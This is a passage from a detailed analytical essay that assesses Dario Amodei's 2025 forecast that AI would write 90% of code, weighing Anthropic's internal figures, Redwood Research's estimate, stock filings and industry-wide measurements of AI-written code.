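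Amodei's phrase "is writing" describes use, which depends on people adopting the models. A reader could still take him to mean that AI would be *able* to write 90% of the code, because much of his talk was about what models could do.

Amodei most plausibly believed that the prediction applied to Anthropic's own code, because that is the only version he had good grounds for. But nothing he said would have led his audience to that narrower reading, so it is fairer to judge his public statement literally, as a prediction about everyone's code.

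### Arvind Krishna's forecast of 20–30%

IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, disagreed the next day at the South by Southwest festival in Texas. He thought the share would be "more like 20-30%". He gave no deadline for that figure, but he was responding to Amodei's timeline. According to *AI and quantum computing*, IBM's own account of the talk, he doubted that AI would be able to do 90% of coding tasks in six months.

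Slashdot's *IBM CEO Doesn't Think AI Will Replace Programmers Anytime Soon* gives the CEO's reasoning. He said AI suited some very simple uses, but that there were as many complicated ones where its share was "going to be zero". If that means half of all code was out of reach, AI could write at most 50%. His estimate of 20–30% would mean AI wrote about half of the simple code. On that reading, he and Amodei disagree mainly about whether AI's share of the complicated half would stay at zero.

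Krishna's range quickly failed as a lasting limit on how much code AI could write. Google's reported share exceeded it within weeks, and the company's later figure of 75% leaves at most a quarter of its new code written without AI. Krishna may still have been closer than Amodei for the industry as a whole in September 2025.

Krishna also argued that AI would not reduce the number of programmers, because a company whose staff can write 30% more code will want more code written. (If AI writes all of the extra 30%, it writes 30 of every 130 lines, or 23%, which fits his range.) He said the most productive company gains market share and can then offer more products. That may be true of one company, but if all its competitors also become 30% more productive, they can't all gain market share.

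Krishna and Amodei disagreed less about the near future than the coverage suggested, since both expected AI to make programmers more productive. They disagreed more about the long term. Krishna did not believe that current AI systems would lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as people across most intellectual work, while Amodei expected AI to do everything people can. Krishna's estimates have since grown. Millward (2026), in *In The Age Of AI, ‘Who Do You Want To Trust?’*, reported in August that Krishna believed AI could raise productivity by 30–40%, and by 10 to 20 times in extreme cases. Gains of that size would require AI to do much more than write 20–30% of the code.

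### The ladder from code to jobs

Amodei returned to his forecast in a February 2026 conversation with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Patel objected that the share of lines is a poor measure of progress, since in one sense compilers already write all the lines. Amodei agreed, calling 90% of lines "a very weak criterion", and said people had "repeatedly misunderstood" his predictions. He then set out a series of milestones, each harder to reach than the last. The table puts them beside the closest thing he said in March 2025.

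| Milestone, February 2026 | Closest statement, March 2025 |
|---|---|
| AI writes 90% of the lines of code | 90% of the code in three to six months |
| AI writes all the lines | "Essentially all" of the code, possibly in twelve months |
| AI does 90% of engineers' tasks from end to end | AI takes over the "little islands" of human work "eventually" |
| AI does all of engineers' present tasks | AI can do everything that people can, with no date |
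| Demand for software engineers falls by 90% | No forecast |

The end-to-end tasks include compiling programs, setting up the computers they run on, testing features and writing memos. Amodei said engineers would still have work even after AI did all of today's tasks, because they could manage the systems and take on higher-level projects. But he expected demand for engineers to fall by 90% at some point, and again gave no date.

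He also said that going from 90% of lines to all of them makes a big difference to productivity. If every line takes equally long to write, the speed-up for the engineer in the earlier example, who spends 12 hours of a 40-hour week writing code, rises only from 1.37 to 1.43. Amodei's claim makes more sense if the last lines are the hardest. If the final 10% take up half of the 12 hours, AI that writes the other 90% saves six hours, for a speed-up of 1.18, and AI that writes everything still gives a speed-up of 1.43. An engineer who never has to step in can also leave several agents running at once.

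Amodei's own estimate of the benefits shows how weak the 90% criterion is. He told Patel that coding models were speeding up Anthropic's work by perhaps 15–20% overall, compared with about 5% six months earlier, in August 2025, which was within the window of his forecast. If AI was writing 90% of Anthropic's code by then, as he says it was, the company as a whole was working only about 5% faster.

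Patel doubted even gains of that size, citing a study in which experienced developers felt more productive with AI tools but were about 20% less productive. Amodei answered that Anthropic was under too much commercial pressure to fool itself, and that it saw the results every few months in new models. This argument is only moderately strong, because Amazon was under commercial pressure too, and some of its employees still ran pointless tasks to raise their AI scores.

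### Clarification or retreat

The ladder fairly clarifies what Amodei meant about jobs. The 2025 transcript supports his complaint that people had misread him, because in the sentence after the forecast he listed the work programmers would keep.

Amodei narrowed the forecast when he told Patel that the 90% had happened "at least at some places", naming Anthropic and many people who use its models. He had not included that limit in March 2025. The ladder separates different amounts of AI involvement but does not set how many companies must reach each milestone, which was the vaguest part of the original forecast.

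Amodei gave Patel a good explanation of why adoption varies. A start-up can begin using Claude Code at once. A large company must pass legal and security checks, and its leaders must justify the cost and plan how to introduce the tool to perhaps 3,000 developers. He said this puts big companies many months behind. If he already thought so in March 2025, he can't have expected AI to write 90% of the world's code within six months, and he should have mentioned the limit. If he came to appreciate it later, "at least at some places" is a correction. Either way, the people who took him literally did not misunderstand him on this point.

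He also remembered the forecast as eight or nine months old when it was eleven, which would make its deadline two or three months later than it was. He did not mention that he had once predicted AI would be writing essentially all the code by a date that was then only a month away. Two months after that date, Anthropic's figure for merged code was still just above 80%.

### The Davos forecast

At the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos in January 2026, Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist, asked Amodei whether he still expected AI at the level of a Nobel laureate by 2026 or 2027. According to the Forum's transcript, he replied, "I think, I don't know, we might be six to 12 months away" from a model that does "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do end to end. That would be between July 2026 and January 2027.

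Small (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Says AI Could Replace Software Engineers*, turned this into a warning that engineers "may soon be an extinct species". Amodei had talked about who would do the work, and he was interested in whether AI could speed up the building of better AI. He said that chip manufacturing and model training time would slow this process, which could easily take a few years.

On the ladder, "maybe all" corresponds to AI doing all of engineers' present tasks, but "most" could mean anything over half, a lower bar than 90%. The forecast contains four hedges in one sentence, which makes it nearly as hard to refute as Garman's. Amodei was firmer with Patel but gave a later date. He said that AI would be capable of end-to-end coding in "one or two years", which means February 2027 at the earliest, just after the period in his Davos forecast ends. The two statements are compatible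 if his Davos forecast described what might happen and his podcast forecast described what he expected.

By December 2026, with weeks of the window left, AI had taken over much of the work at Anthropic. In its June account, Anthropic reported that engineers could give Claude a loosely described problem and let it choose the method. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. In one such session, Claude took about two hours to find the single setting that made a routine upgrade crash tens of thousands of training jobs, which would normally have taken a person two or three days. Another copy of Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, so the 76% may be too high. Even if it is accurate, about a quarter of those sessions failed or needed correcting.

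People still chose the goals, and Anthropic reported large gaps in Claude's judgment in choosing them. At Davos, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, had predicted a similar pattern for science. He said coding and mathematics were easier to automate because their results can be verified, while coming up with the right question was "much much harder".

People also had trouble keeping up with their agents. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August employees' agents worked six hours for every hour the employees worked. That is about 86% of the combined hours, but it doesn't measure the agents' share of the useful work, because an agent can spend an hour on a dead end. Reading everything their agents produced would have taken even non-technical employees half the week. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes,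 with every one asking for my attention’*, reported that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for a person. Some of these agents may have needed only permission to continue, but a model that did engineers' work from end to end would not have to wait so often.

"Most" is therefore plausible for Anthropic's engineers if it refers to the number of tasks, though Anthropic has not published that figure. "All" looks wrong even at Anthropic. Even "most" is doubtful at DeepMind, where people still contributed to the great majority of code changes in October. Independent forecasters also place full automation in the future. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an "Automated Coder" as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August, the forecasters were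 still estimating when one would arrive.

Whether AI will reach the later milestones depends partly on whether better models alone can take over the remaining human work. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, divide software development into deciding what to build, executing it and delivering it. They argue that AI compresses execution, but that better models alone will not do the same for deciding and delivering. Amodei's "little islands" consist largely of those two kinds of work, but he expects AI to take them over.

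One of Anthropic's tests gives Amodei some support on decision-making. The company took 129 moments when its researchers had gone down a wrong path and asked its models for a better next step. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. Because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, the test can't show that the models have better judgment than its researchers. It does suggest that models are getting better at this kind of judgment, at least on small decisions. The test doesn't measure delivery, which customers, regulators and other teams can delay however good the model is.

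Demand for engineers has not fallen by anything close to 90%. Anthropic tripled in size in a year and was still adding technical jobs, according to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. But the junior share of its technical hires fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9% in 2026. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), which draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, similarly found few layoffs but reduced hiring.

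Amodei has gone back and forth on how AI will affect jobs. In May 2026 he said that when AI does 90% of a job, the remaining 10% expands to fill people's time and makes them about ten times as productive, according to Fortune (2026). In June he said that significant and lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". In July Anthropic's economist Peter McCrory wrote that the company did not yet see a significant effect of AI on the American labor market.

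## Whether AI came to write 90% of the code at Anthropic

Amodei began describing his forecast as correct around the time its six months ran out. According to Redwood Research, he said in September 2025 that "70, 80, 90% of the code written at Anthropic is written by Claude". Only the top of that range matches his March prediction, and the range is wide, since people write three times as much of the code at 70% as at 90%.

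Amodei was bolder in October at Dreamforce, the annual conference of the software company Salesforce. He told the company's chief executive, Marc Benioff, that some people thought the prediction was wrong, but that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei said it was true "on many teams" but "not uniformly".

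That answer changes the claim a good deal. If AI writes 90% of the code on half of a company's teams and 40% on the other half, and every team produces the same amount of code, AI writes 65% of the company's code. Headlines such as The Daily Star's *AI writes 90% of company code at Anthropic, says CEO* (2025) left out the qualification.

According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*, Amodei also told Benioff that teams were roughly ten times as productive and that Anthropic would need at least as many engineers as before. A 90% share implies a tenfold gain only if engineers still write as much code by hand as they used to and Claude's code is just as useful as theirs. Anthropic's own data from that summer showed nothing close to a tenfold gain.

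Others still judged the forecast as a claim about everyone's code. When The Information asked Claude to grade it on that basis, Claude gave it an F. This is weak evidence, since Claude was only summarizing industry surveys. Rahul Sonwalkar, a start-up founder, told the same publication he wouldn't be surprised if AI wrote or first drafted 90% of frontend code, which creates the part of a website or app that users see.

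### Redwood Research's estimate

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, made the most careful outside assessment later in October. He had already read Amodei's forecast charitably, as applying only to Anthropic, and then had to decide which of Anthropic's code to count.

Greenblatt took the 90% to refer to code from the kind of work that Anthropic's employees do or might otherwise have done, measured mainly by what goes into the company's repositories. This excludes programs that models write during reinforcement learning. Models can write and discard huge numbers of these programs, which no employee would have written, so counting them would make the 90% figure almost meaningless. He also left out synthetic data, which AI generates to train other AI, and probably scripts that nobody merges.

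His reading was also generous in counting code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand, such as a web page for browsing an experiment's results, as long as an employee might plausibly have written something like it. Agents produce a lot of such code, which raises AI's share.

Greenblatt concluded that Claude wrote about 90% of merged lines on a minority of teams and "more like 50%" across the company. He thought the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50% if the count included all code that had any use, even scripts that ran once, though this was hard to measure. The forecast was therefore probably wrong under the usual meaning of writing code, but might have been right under a much broader one.

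Greenblatt's 50% estimate is an informed guess based on Amodei's public statements, private conversations with people at Anthropic, and a remark by an Anthropic employee at a conference called The Curve. The employee had put the share at 90%, which Greenblatt came to consider "straightforwardly false". Nobody outside Anthropic could check Greenblatt's estimate at the time, because the company had not published a measured share.

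He also guessed that a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive. The earlier speed-up formula somewhat supports this. Even if checking the code took no time, an engineer would have to spend 56% of the week writing code for a 90% share to double the speed of the work. A reader of the essay objected that engineers are responsible for the quality of whatever they merge, and would have expected at least a fourfold gain. By the same formula, a fourfold gain would require an engineer to spend 83% of the week writing code.

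The reader's argument has some merit, because reviewed code is unlikely to be worthless. But well-made code can still matter little. For example, the web page for browsing results may work perfectly but save a researcher only ten minutes a month.

### What "a little over 1 bit" means

Greenblatt tried to quantify how wrong Amodei had been. Amodei had given no probability, so Greenblatt inferred one from the phrase "three to six months". He assumed that Amodei's median estimate was about four and a half months and that Amodei thought the forecast was about 65% likely to come true within six. He then estimated that, if he had given his own probabilities in March, he would have won "a little over 1 bit" of credit from Amodei.

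A bit here measures how much better one forecaster did than another. Each forecaster gets credit for the probability they gave to what actually happened, and a lead of one bit means having given it twice the probability. On Greenblatt's interpretation, Amodei gave a 35% chance that AI would not reach 90% within six months. Someone who gave that outcome a 75% chance did about 2.1 times as well, which is a lead of 1.1 bits:

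lead in bits = log₂(0.75 ÷ 0.35) ≈ 1.1

An observer who had thought the two forecasters equally likely to be the better guide to AI progress should now put the odds at about two to one against Amodei, which is a modest change. Even a forecaster who had been certain of failure would have gained only about 1.5 bits, because someone who gives an event a 65% chance should expect to be wrong about a third of the time.

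The score depends heavily on the 65% confidence assumed for Amodei. If he had been 90% confident, the same rival would have led by about 2.9 bits, or more than seven to one. Greenblatt had predicted that the forecast would fail, but he did not write down a full set of probabilities in March, so his side of the comparison is also a reconstruction.

He expected Anthropic to reach 90% about nine to 15 months after the forecast, between December 2025 and June 2026. By that estimate, Amodei was right about the direction but months too early.

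### The criticism and the praise

Greenblatt was troubled less by the missed deadline than by what Amodei said afterwards. Amodei had called the prediction "absolutely true", partly retracted this a moment later, and let the first version circulate. Greenblatt did not blame the journalists who repeated it. He advised readers not to trust Amodei's off-the-cuff statements much, even about something as simple as this percentage. He wrote that if Anthropic thought the number mattered, it should publish it and explain the method, for example in a system card, the document an AI company issues with a new model to describe its abilities and risks.

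The criticism seems fair. Amodei runs the company and could have asked for a measured figure before declaring success. Greenblatt acknowledged that someone who read the whole exchange with Benioff closely could get roughly the right idea, and that people often misquote Amodei.

Greenblatt also praised Amodei for making a forecast that others could check, and worried that his essay would discourage executives from making more such forecasts. He wanted them to predict, three to 12 months ahead, things that matter more than lines of code, such as which engineering tasks AI could do alone and how much it was speeding up Anthropic's engineers.

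### What Anthropic's staff reported in August 2025

In August 2025, within the period the forecast covered, researchers at Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of the company's engineers and researchers. They interviewed 53 of them at length and analyzed 200,000 transcripts of Claude Code sessions from February and August. They published the results in December but gave no figure for the share of code that Claude wrote.

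The respondents were probably more enthusiastic about Claude than their colleagues. About half had answered a notice on internal message boards, and the rest were the 31% who replied out of 207 people the researchers contacted directly. The answers were also not anonymous, and an employee might hesitate to tell Anthropic that its main product helped little.

On average, respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, and that it made them 50% more productive, up from 20%. More than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work to it. Some may have taken "fully delegate" to mean not checking the work at all, while others may have included work that needed only a light check.

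The 59% figure is the share of work in which respondents used Claude, not the share of their code that it wrote. Debugging was the most common daily use, reported by 55% of respondents, while 42% used Claude daily to understand existing code and only 37% to build new features. These figures are hard to reconcile with Claude writing 90% of the company's code that month, particularly because the sample leaned towards enthusiasts. They don't rule this out, because a few heavy users could have produced a large part of the lines.

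The low figure for delegation is weaker evidence against Amodei, because an engineer can have Claude write every line and still correct it at each step. The transcripts suggest people were working somewhat like this. By August, Claude took about 21 actions in a row without a person's help, up from about ten in February, while people still averaged about four messages per session.

The study also found that each engineer merged 67% more pull requests a day after Anthropic's engineering organization adopted Claude Code. This increase and the 50% productivity gain that employees reported both fit Greenblatt's guess of less than a twofold gain, and both are far below the tenfold gain that Amodei described to Benioff two months later. Some respondents spent more time on tasks when they used Claude, because they had to clean up its code or understand what it had done.

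Respondents estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without it. Since they used Claude in 59% of their work, this is about 16% of all their work. Much of this added work was documentation, extra tests, small tools and exploratory projects. This supports Greenblatt's argument that AI's share of code rises partly because people use it for work they would otherwise have skipped.

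### The count of merged lines in 2026

Over the following winter, individual Anthropic engineers said that Claude wrote all of their code. In January 2026, a company spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the figure for the company as a whole was 70–90%, the same range Amodei had used in September.

According to Nolan (2026), Marina Favaro and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published *When AI builds itself* on 4 June 2026. It gave the first measured share of Anthropic's code written by AI, which was more than 80% of merged lines in May 2026, up from less than 5% before the Claude Code preview.

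By this count, the company was still below 90% eight months after the forecast's latest possible deadline. Favaro and Clark gave no measurement for the leaders' broader estimate of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experiments. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* nonetheless put the leaders' estimate in its headline and the measured figure in the text.

The 80% figure is probably too low. Anthropic acknowledges that its system for crediting lines misses some that Claude wrote, and that other software generated some of the rest.

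Suppose engineers merge 100 lines of code and the system credits 80 to Claude. Of the other 20, suppose Claude wrote four that the system missed, other programs generated eight, and people wrote eight. Claude would then have written 84 of the 92 lines written by Claude or people, which is 91%. Anthropic has not published the actual numbers of missed and program-generated lines. If the system missed none, other programs would have to generate more than 11 of the 20 for Claude's share of the remaining lines to reach 90%.

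The eightfold rise in merged code per engineer since 2024 suggests the correction is large. If an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024, almost all without Claude's help, the same engineer would now merge 800. Claude would have written at least 80% of those, or 640, leaving up to 160 unaccounted for. Engineers who mostly direct and review Claude's work are unlikely to type more than they did in 2024, so a good part of the 160 probably came from Claude or other software. The calculation is rough, because the 80% figure covers the whole company and the eightfold increase is for a typical engineer.

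The AI-written share of Anthropic's merged code could therefore have passed 90% by May or June 2026, at the end of the period Greenblatt had predicted, but it had not according to the company's own published count.

### Whether the extra code was useful

Anthropic acknowledges that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates how much more its engineers get done. Merged lines per engineer were flat from 2021 to 2024. They began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026 as agents began to work alone for longer. Anthropic gives two different baselines for the increase, comparing 2026 with 2024 in one place and with 2021–2025 in another.

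Some of the additional work was clearly valuable. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's service by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the job would have taken a person four years. Nobody would have spent that long on it, so in one sense AI added this work to the total, but customers presumably noticed the difference. Code that nobody would have written by hand can therefore be valuable, though Greenblatt's argument might suggest otherwise.

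Anthropic employees disagree about the quality of Claude's code, but many thought it was still worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about equal by the middle of 2026. If they were right, much of the code Amodei was referring to when he called the 90% claim "absolutely true" was worse than the code it replaced.

The median estimate in the March 2026 poll of research staff was a fourfold gain. The poll covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should have excluded most of the optional extras. Anthropic still thought the estimate somewhat high, because many respondents may not have thought hard about the question and METR has found that developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

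The staff study and the poll suggest that the gain rose from about 1.5 times in August 2025 to somewhere between 1.5 and four times in March 2026. The comparison is loose because the study included product engineers, while the poll covered only research teams. Both figures are also people's impressions of their own work.

### The stock market filing

The newest figures come from the documents Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. On 27 October, LeMagIT's French report on the first version, *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), gave the 90% figure in its headline. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) updated the filing a week later. The amendment, as quoted in Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), states that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the company's code in September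 2026.

This is much stronger evidence than a remark on a conference stage, because investors can sue a company over false statements in such a filing. It partly meets Greenblatt's request for an official figure. But it is less exact about method than the June report, because "contributions" could mean lines of code or whole changes.

If "90% of the code" means 90% of merged lines, AI reached that share at Anthropic between May and September 2026, by the company's own count. That was 14 to 18 months after Amodei predicted it would take three to six months.

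The two official figures allow a rough check of Greenblatt's estimate. The ratio of Claude's lines to all others was about 4:1 in May and about 9:1 in September. If the ratio had grown at the same pace since October 2025, it would have started at just under 1:1, or a share of about 49%. The close match with his 50% is partly luck, because both official figures are minimums. If the true shares were 88% in May and 91% in September, the same calculation would give about 81% for October 2025.

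The filing also reported that in the third quarter of 2026, the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. The June report had given a figure of eight times for the second quarter, so either output rose more than fivefold within a few months or the two figures measure different things. The June report described its figure both as an average and as that of a typical engineer, but an average can be far above what a typical engineer contributes. For example, if nine engineers in ten contribute eight times as much as in 2024 and the tenth contributes 378 times as much, the average is 45 times.

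An engineer who contributed 100 lines a day in 2024 would now contribute 4,500. If Claude wrote 90% of them, the engineer would still have typed 450, more than four times their total daily output in 2024. If engineers typed no more than they did in 2024, they wrote at most about 2% of the code. It would then be reasonable to say that AI was writing "essentially all" of Anthropic's code. AI would have reached that level about six months later than Amodei suggested if his twelve months ran from the day he spoke, or roughly on time if they ran from the deadline for 90%.

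Anthropic did not conclude that its research had sped up to match. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing risk as its models improve, sets a threshold for when AI has drastically accelerated progress. According to Europa Press, Anthropic warned in the filing that it might reach this threshold imminently, basing the warning on internal estimates and expectations for future models, not current ones. Anthropic added that the relevant data arrive late, so it might recognize an acceleration only after it had happened.

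Claude's share of the code was much larger than its share of the work. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code but led about a quarter of its AI research and development. "Leads" is open to interpretation, but people were evidently still in charge of most of the work.

The table compares each figure with the 90% Amodei predicted, assuming he meant Anthropic's own code. His deadline was 10 September 2025 at the latest.

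| Date | Denominator | AI's share | Verdict on 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before late February 2025 | Merged code | Low single digits | Starting point |
| September 2025 | "The code written at Anthropic" | "70, 80, 90%", according to Amodei | Not shown; probably false for merged code |
| October 2025 | Code on "many teams" | 90%, according to Amodei | True of some teams, probably a minority |
| October 2025 | Merged code | About 50%, by Greenblatt's estimate | Missed |
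| October 2025 | All useful code, including scripts run once | Closer to 90% than 50%, by Greenblatt's estimate | Possibly met |
| January 2026 | Code across the company | 70–90%, according to a spokesperson | Unclear |
| May 2026 | Merged lines | More than 80% | Missed as counted; possibly met after correcting for known gaps |
| June 2026 | All code, including scripts and experiments | 90% or more, by leaders' estimate | Probably met, but without a published measurement |
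| September 2026 | Contributions to the company's code | More than 90% | Met, about a year late |

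## How much code AI writes across the industry

Nobody has measured AI's share of all the code that professional programmers write, which is what Amodei's forecast covered if taken literally. Most of that code is in private repositories, and few of the companies that own them publish figures. Researchers instead use public code, programmers' own estimates and the records of companies that monitor their engineering teams. Their results for mid-2026 range from about 5% to just over 50%, largely because they count different things.

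### Recognizing AI code by its style

In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to judge from the code alone whether a person or an AI had written a given function (a block of code that does one job). Most of their human examples were functions from 2018, before AI could write usable code. For the AI examples, one language model described each human function in English, and a second wrote a new function from the description. Both versions did the same job, so the classifier had to learn how AI's style differs from people's. In tests on new examples, its score was equivalent to picking out the AI-written function in 96% of human–AI pairs.

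The researchers applied the classifier to public GitHub code written in the programming language Python up to the end of 2024. The version in Science, *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), covers more than 30 million commits by 160,097 developers and estimates that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States. Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code* gives 24% for France, 23% for Germany, 20% for India, 15% for Russia and 12% for China. The American share was about 5% in 2022.

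The data end ten weeks before Amodei's forecast, so they show roughly the industry's starting point. For AI to write 90% of code by September 2025, the ratio of AI-written to human-written code would have had to rise about 22-fold even in the leading country.

The study covers only open-source Python, and programmers who use other languages or work on private code may rely on AI more or less. Many Chinese programmers use a rival site, Gitee, which makes the figure for China especially uncertain. The study counts each function equally, whether it has three lines or 100. The researchers estimated that AI had raised output, measured in code contributions, by only 3.6%, so programmers could already get a good deal of code from AI without producing much more.

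### Commits that agents sign

Newer counts search public repositories for the signatures that AI tools leave on commits. Claude Code, for example, normally adds a line naming Claude as co-author. Kinlan, in *damn claude, that's a lot of commits*, counted 180,000 Claude Code commits in the week of 29 September 2025, about 0.7% of all public commits on GitHub. In the week of 16 March 2026 there were 2.6 million, or 4.5%, and commits signed by any AI tool, including Claude Code, made up about 5%.

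The rate was similar in important open-source projects. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) examined 5,682 GitHub repositories behind packages that much other software depends on. The share of commits with a declared AI contribution rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026, but four in five active repositories had none all year. An earlier count of 15 large projects had found less than 1%. Rerunning that count showed that the result depended much more on which projects were included than on which AI signatures were searched for.

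Figures for pull requests are higher. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) found a coding agent's mark on 21% of 1,805 public pull requests sampled in late October and on 17.8% of 1,990 sampled a month later. Each sample came from only two windows of time, so the drop may be due to chance.

All these counts are minimums, because many tools don't sign their work. When a programmer commits a function that an AI tool such as Cursor wrote in the editor, the history may show only the programmer's name. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) searched more than 180 million repositories for several kinds of trace. It found 850,157 Claude Code commits in its October 2025 data. A search for Anthropic's bot account alone would have found about one in 30 of them. The December 2024 data included no commits signed by Cursor, although 28,909 projects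 contained its configuration file. More than a third of the projects with Claude configuration files in April 2026 had no signed Claude commits. Some teams also combine several commits into one when they merge, which can delete the signature.

The share of commits also understates the share of lines. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) found that commits made with an agent's help are larger than those people write alone.

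Kinlan's totals suggest that much AI work goes unsigned. Weekly public commits rose from 27.7 million to 57.8 million in the six months between his two counts, and signed Claude Code commits account for only about 2.4 million of that increase. Programmers can't have doubled the amount they write by hand in that time. Unsigned AI work probably explains a good part of the rest, though new users and ordinary automated bots also add commits.

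### Programmers' own estimates

The Sonar survey mentioned earlier took place in October 2025, just after the date by which Amodei had predicted AI would write 90% of code. According to Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), 979 of the 1,149 participants answered the question about their share of AI code. On average, they estimated that AI had "generated or significantly assisted" 42% of the code they committed that year.

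That figure is higher than the actual share of code written by AI, because it includes code that AI only helped write and leaves out people who don't use AI at work.

DX, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, counts only merged code that AI generated and nobody substantially rewrote. In DX's *AI-assisted engineering Q4 impact report*, developers at 266 companies put the share at 22% for the last quarter of 2025, about half of Sonar's figure. DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026) reports 27.4% for the first quarter of 2026 and 51.9% for the second.

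A near doubling in three months is hard to take literally. A jump in the spring is plausible, because agents had improved sharply in November 2025 and companies needed time to adopt them. But the sample had also grown to more than 400 companies, which may explain part of the increase. DX treats the answers as estimates of how much coding work people delegate to AI, not as measurements of code.

The largest survey is JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026). JetBrains, which makes programming editors, asked more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026 how they had produced their code for work in the previous month. On average, they said agents had fully generated 47% of it, and that they had written 38% themselves with some AI help and 27% with none.

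These averages add up to 112% because developers chose ranges, such as 21–40%, and JetBrains used the midpoints. If the averages are scaled down to total 100%, agents wrote about 42% of the code and people wrote about 24% without AI. Even if all code written with any AI help is counted, AI's share was only about 76%.

The JetBrains figure of 42% is an average across developers, so it doesn't account for how much code each one produced. About 31% of the developers relied heavily on agents and got 84% of their code from them. If each of these developers produced three times as much code as each of the others, the agents' share of all the code would be about 57%.

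JetBrains (2026) reports that 90% of developers in the same survey used agents at work at least once a week, but only about 22% had agents write more than 80% of their code.

Jellyfish, another company that sells software for tracking engineering work, measures the share instead of asking about it. At its median customer, 28% of all code added in merged pull requests was AI-assisted in July 2026. This definition should give a higher figure than DX's, which excludes code that people substantially rewrote, but Jellyfish's figure is little more than half of DX's.

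The figure from tracking software is probably too low, because an employer's software is unlikely to detect AI use through personal accounts, which Sonar found among 35% of developers. The survey figure is probably too high, because programmers may exaggerate their AI use, especially if their employer treats it as a sign of good performance. Jellyfish's estimate of the share of companies that generate most of their code with AI also fell from 64% in early 2026 to 27% by March, almost certainly because its method changed.

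### How much of the extra code became finished software

Work records from companies that adopted AI agents show a much smaller effect than Anthropic saw. If AI had been writing nearly all the industry's code, these companies should have changed about as much as Anthropic did. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses Jellyfish's data on code, task lists and calendars at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026.

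Chen and Stratton compared how much each firm changed after adopting AI with how much firms that adopted it later, or never, changed over the same period. Simply comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't would be misleading, because fast-growing firms may adopt it sooner. If an early adopter goes from 100 pull requests a week to 140, while a firm that doesn't yet have the tool goes from 100 to 115, the tool's estimated effect is 25 of the 40 extra pull requests.

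This comparison works only if the two firms would otherwise have grown at the same rate. Chen and Stratton think that is plausible, because much of the difference in timing comes from how long firms take to complete security checks, legal approval and pilot projects.

Chen and Stratton found that agents increased lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. Older tools, such as code completion, had increased them by 5–12%, though only the rise in commits was statistically significant. Neither kind of tool led to a statistically significant increase in the number of tasks that firms finished and released. For agents, the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. The tasks had not become longer either, judging by the lengths that Chen and Stratton predicted from the task descriptions.

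Review delayed the extra code. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, and reviewers wrote more comments and sent back a larger share of changes for correction. Suppose a team has just enough time to review the 50 changes it submits each week. If agents raise that to 61, either 11 changes wait or engineers give up other work to review them. If the changes also need more correction, some need a second review, which lengthens the queue further.

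The study doesn't measure AI's share of code, and the 30% increase in lines doesn't reveal it, because agents write code that engineers would otherwise have typed as well as additional code. The study also averages over whole firms, including engineers who never used the agents, and it ends in March 2026, before the jump that DX reported. But a typical firm in the data clearly fell far short of Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code.

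Individual enthusiasts' output changed much more. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, comparing each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer a year earlier. Those who had adopted all three kinds of tool (code completion, agents that work alongside a person, and agents that work alone) made 180% more commits and added about 17 times as many lines of code, but published only 30% more releases.

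If those developers typed no more than before, AI wrote about 94% of their lines. Amodei's 90% may therefore have been true of keen users working in public repositories, though a few people who generate enormous amounts of code can greatly raise such an average. Much of the new software also had few users. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps but no increase in how much people used them in the apps' first three months.

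### METR's trials with experienced developers

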